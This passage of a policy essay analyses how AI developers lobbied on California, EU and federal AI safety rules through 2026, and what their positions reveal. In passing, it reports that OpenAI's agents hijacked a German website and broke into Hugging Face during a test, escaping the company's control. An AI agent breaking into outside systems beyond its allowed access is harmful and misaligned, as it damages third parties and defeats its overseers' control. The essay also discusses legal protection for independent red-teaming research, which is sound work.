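Anthropic also offered to accept more liability in return for less supervision. Under its proposal, if a catastrophe killed many people or did more than $500 million in damage, a court could consider the quality of the developer's safety plan when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care. A company that feared having its own documents used against it would not have proposed this. But the offer may cost less than it appears to. If the chance of such a catastrophe were one in 1,000 a year and the developer were liable for $10 billion, the expected cost would be $10 million a year, and a company can't pay more than it owns.

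The letters contain little sign that fear of precedent was a motive. Anthropic feared that a burdensome first law would discredit all regulation of catastrophic risk, which is almost the opposite of fearing a slippery slope. A company worried about later rules would also be unlikely to volunteer, as Anthropic did to Newsom, that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once companies knew what worked.

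OpenAI opposed the amended bill in a letter with the same date as Anthropic's second one. The company argued that national security and competition with China called for federal rules rather than "a patchwork of state laws". Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing safety plans about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. But it objected to who would regulate, and never claimed that the plans would be hard to write.

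A preference for federal law doesn't commit a company to much if Congress is unlikely to pass any. OpenAI named three federal bills it supported, which it described as backing a government institute for AI safety, widening access to research tools and paying for education. None would have required OpenAI to make its models safer. Anthropic agreed that national security issues might be best handled federally, but it doubted that Congress would act in time.

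Meta had a better case that the bill would not work. It complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", and a performance standard does need a reliable test, like the one New York used for cigarettes. Meta also published its models' weights, so it would have found a duty to prevent misuse harder to meet than a developer that could monitor its users would. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024) quotes Google's complaint that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. That complaint could fit any of the motives.

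The bill's protection for whistleblowers would have cost developers almost nothing unless an employee had something to report. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about it in their long letters, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI* (2024). Anthropic supported the principle but wanted the protection to cover only employees who reported false statements about a safety plan or failures to follow it. It feared that broader protection would let people leak trade secrets over unrelated grievances.

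The next year California considered a milder bill, SB 53, which became law. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, as Anthropic had asked lawmakers to do in the earlier bill. Anthropic supported SB 53, but two trade groups opposed it and three others opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further. A $1 million penalty is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The trade groups may have been thinking about what other states would do next, though a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one member wants.

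### The European code that Meta refused

The European Union's AI Act placed duties on developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, and a code of practice, separate from the one on marking AI-generated text, explained how to fulfil them. Signing was voluntary, and developers could opt out of individual chapters. But the European Commission said it would use the code as the benchmark for compliance, according to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025).

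Meta still refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. In *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties. Kaplan also thought its measures went far beyond the law. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would sign, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Meta rejects EU’s AI Code of Practice*.

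After refusing to sign the code, Meta still had to comply with the AI Act, but in a way it worked out itself, which is what a firm that wanted control of its methods would choose. A firm that mainly wanted certainty would have been more inclined to sign, since following the code was the safest way to satisfy the regulator. Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty is therefore a little odd, unless he thought the code itself was vague.

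Copyright may also have mattered, because the code restricted how companies could collect copyrighted material and Meta was then defending a lawsuit from authors over the books it had used for training. But Meta could have opted out of a chapter it disliked, so copyright doesn't explain why it rejected the whole code. Meta later agreed to the EU's code on marking AI text, so it doesn't object to all such codes.

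### The campaign for one federal law

By early 2025, AI companies had largely stopped warning about danger and asking for regulation. Axios (2025) reported that they now spoke confidently about the policies they needed to keep growing and beat China. A major aim of the wider technology industry was a federal law that would preempt, or override, state laws on AI.

The AI industry lost the first big vote on state regulation in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts both events and the attempts in Congress that followed.

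In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that reversed much of this by letting states keep any rule that protected people more than the federal law did.

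The companies' best argument is that different state laws can be hard to obey at once. At a panel in December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of laws that make a service check its users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect to do so. He also warned that smaller businesses might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

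His group estimates that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government by 2035. That figure is a poor measure of what the laws cost developers, because $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption.

Offering companies the strictest state rule as the national rule would test the argument. A company that wanted only consistency should accept, so a refusal would suggest that it objected to how strict the rule was. Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel, made a similar proposal, suggesting that Congress find the strongest state protections and match them. Schruers said that overriding state laws "for its own sake is not really an objective", but he wanted a consistent standard that avoided unnecessary barriers, so he could still reject Butler's proposal.

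The federal government, as well as companies, tried to stop state AI laws. In February 2026, the White House told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law. The state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

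The AI industry also funded both sides in elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, favours a single national framework. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. These donations are better evidence than speeches because they cost money, though Brockman's donation was his own, not OpenAI's.

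### Who may test a model

A developer that wants control over its models will probably be reluctant to let outsiders test them for faults, even when this costs very little. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a way to allow such testing and found that leading developers' terms of service could discourage independent safety research. For example, a researcher who tests whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon has to ask it for that help, and the developer may then close the researcher's account or sue.

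"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who test models in good faith and report what they find responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The direct cost would mostly be staff time spent reading the reports and telling researchers apart from criminals. Neither promise would oblige a developer to change a model, but the developer would lose the power to decide who examines the model and what they look for.

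Developers reasonably worry that someone trying to misuse a model could claim to be a researcher, and that a promise not to close researchers' accounts could give that person time to succeed. Longpre and colleagues suggested having independent reviewers, such as universities, approve researchers in advance, which would reduce this risk. If a developer still refused to make the promise, its refusal would be harder to defend on safety grounds.

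Developers have been more open to testers whom they or a government can vet. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside the developer. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company can see far more than a researcher with an ordinary account. But the company gives up little control if it picks the evaluators, can dismiss them and decides what they may publish.

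In its policy statement that week, OpenAI discussed qualified assessors and registered auditors at length but did not mention protecting researchers who test its models uninvited.

### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and that Congress should pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. Under his proposal, developers of the most capable models would face common tests and independent assessments, and would have to report serious incidents. He said OpenAI would also support state laws until Congress acted.

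Lehane endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence.
- SB 1119 requires age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic genes to follow federal screening standards.

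OpenAI's position on SB 1119 suggests that it doesn't oppose state rules on principle, even though it told Wiener in 2024 that states should leave frontier models to the federal government. The bill is also fairly prescriptive, since it names particular features. However, OpenAI already offered parental controls, much as Beretta already supplied locks with its guns.

The timing makes OpenAI's endorsements less impressive. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the legislature had already passed all four bills, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day. Lehane wrote that the company "did not endorse" some of the four in the past, while NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that it had lobbied against some of them.

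OpenAI was also less open about incidents than its policy called for. Lehane wanted companies to notify an organisation promptly when their models break into its systems. Yet that spring, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website, and The Business Times reports that company officials had known about it for weeks without telling the public. Prompt notice is cheap, and developers can adopt it without waiting for Congress.

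### The White House accord

Three weeks later, the government offered developers a much easier arrangement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent board members review the results.

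Nobody can enforce these promises. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Trump called them "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

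The accord now has some deadlines. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates they set. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. These commitments are more specific, but the companies still choose the auditor and write the standards.

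Meta refused to sign a European code that a regulator would use to judge whether the company was obeying the law, but later signed an American accord that no regulator can enforce. The accord asks for outside audits, so Meta can't have objected to every kind of outside scrutiny. Its conduct is consistent with a willingness to accept safety measures as long as no government decides whether they are good enough. However, the two decisions were 14 months apart, with several alarming incidents in between, and refusing a president in person is harder than declining to sign a code.

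OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the accord, but their signatures are weaker evidence that they wanted to avoid regulation. OpenAI had called for mandatory rules 20 days earlier, and Anthropic had supported SB 53.

### Why a company might ask for regulation

OpenAI says it changed its mind because AI had improved so quickly. It made the statement less than two months after announcing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a week after releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. Executives who have just lost control of their agents could well come to believe that their industry needs rules.

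A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI expected rules anyway and wanted to influence them. Lehane hoped that states would pass similar laws which Congress could then adopt nationally, an approach he called "reverse federalism". OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* names the laws the company would like states to copy, which emphasise transparency and public reporting. A national law based on these might replace tougher ones that states would otherwise pass. Smith & Wesson gave a similar reason for signing its agreement. But Lehane also said that harmonised rules should remain open to change, and he never asked Congress to override stricter state laws.

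Some critics close to the White House suspect that large developers want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to build a regulatory "moat". If a law cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 5% for one that takes in $200 million.

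However, Lehane wanted the rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. He also opposed using them to restrict open models, which compete with OpenAI's on price. In 2024, Anthropic had likewise proposed letting a state agency raise the bill's threshold so that it covered fewer developers. These positions would do little to keep competitors out. The critics could reply that the firms most likely to threaten OpenAI are those just reaching the frontier, and that the rules would apply to them as soon as they got there.

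OpenAI's conduct over the next year should help to separate these explanations:

| If OpenAI mainly | Then it should |
|---|---|
| changed its mind about the danger | support a binding federal law even if stricter state laws survive |
| wants to replace stricter state laws | lose interest in a federal law that is only a floor |
| wants to burden smaller rivals | resist exemptions and seek rules that also reach open models |

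Trahan's November outline is the first real test of whether OpenAI has changed its mind, because it includes the mandatory rules OpenAI asked for but no protection from stricter state laws. A company that had changed its mind could reasonably criticise the details, but it shouldn't oppose the bill just because states could set stricter rules.

The November elections have made the test more realistic. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and now hold 30 governorships. But when strict rules look likely, even a company that dislikes regulation has good reason to sound cooperative. Support for a federal law after the election is therefore weaker evidence of a company's views than it would have been in 2024.

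### Whether early rules fix the wrong design

The developers' strongest argument against early regulation is that nobody yet knows which safety methods work. Anthropic made this argument in detail in July 2024. Its executives had spent months drafting the company's safety plan, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company compared such plans to wet clay and warned that a prescriptive law risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices. A training run can also last for months, so a developer can't list every test in advance.

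The history of other products gives this argument some support. New Jersey took 17 years to remove its smart-gun mandate, and AI changes much faster than handguns. For example, a law that only required tests before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

Anthropic's 2024 alternative would probably not have covered the attack either, because developers would have faced the new liability only after mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A company can have many near misses before then, and the proposal would have given it little extra reason to learn from them.

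The argument also applies much more to some rules than to others. A law that requires a particular test or safeguard may pick the wrong one. A duty to publish a safety plan, report incidents or tolerate outside testers doesn't prescribe a method, and it would help regulators find out which methods work, so developers that reject these duties need a different argument. Even for prescriptive rules, the objection was supposed to be temporary. On the timetable Anthropic gave Newsom, such rules could have started to make sense as early as August 2026.
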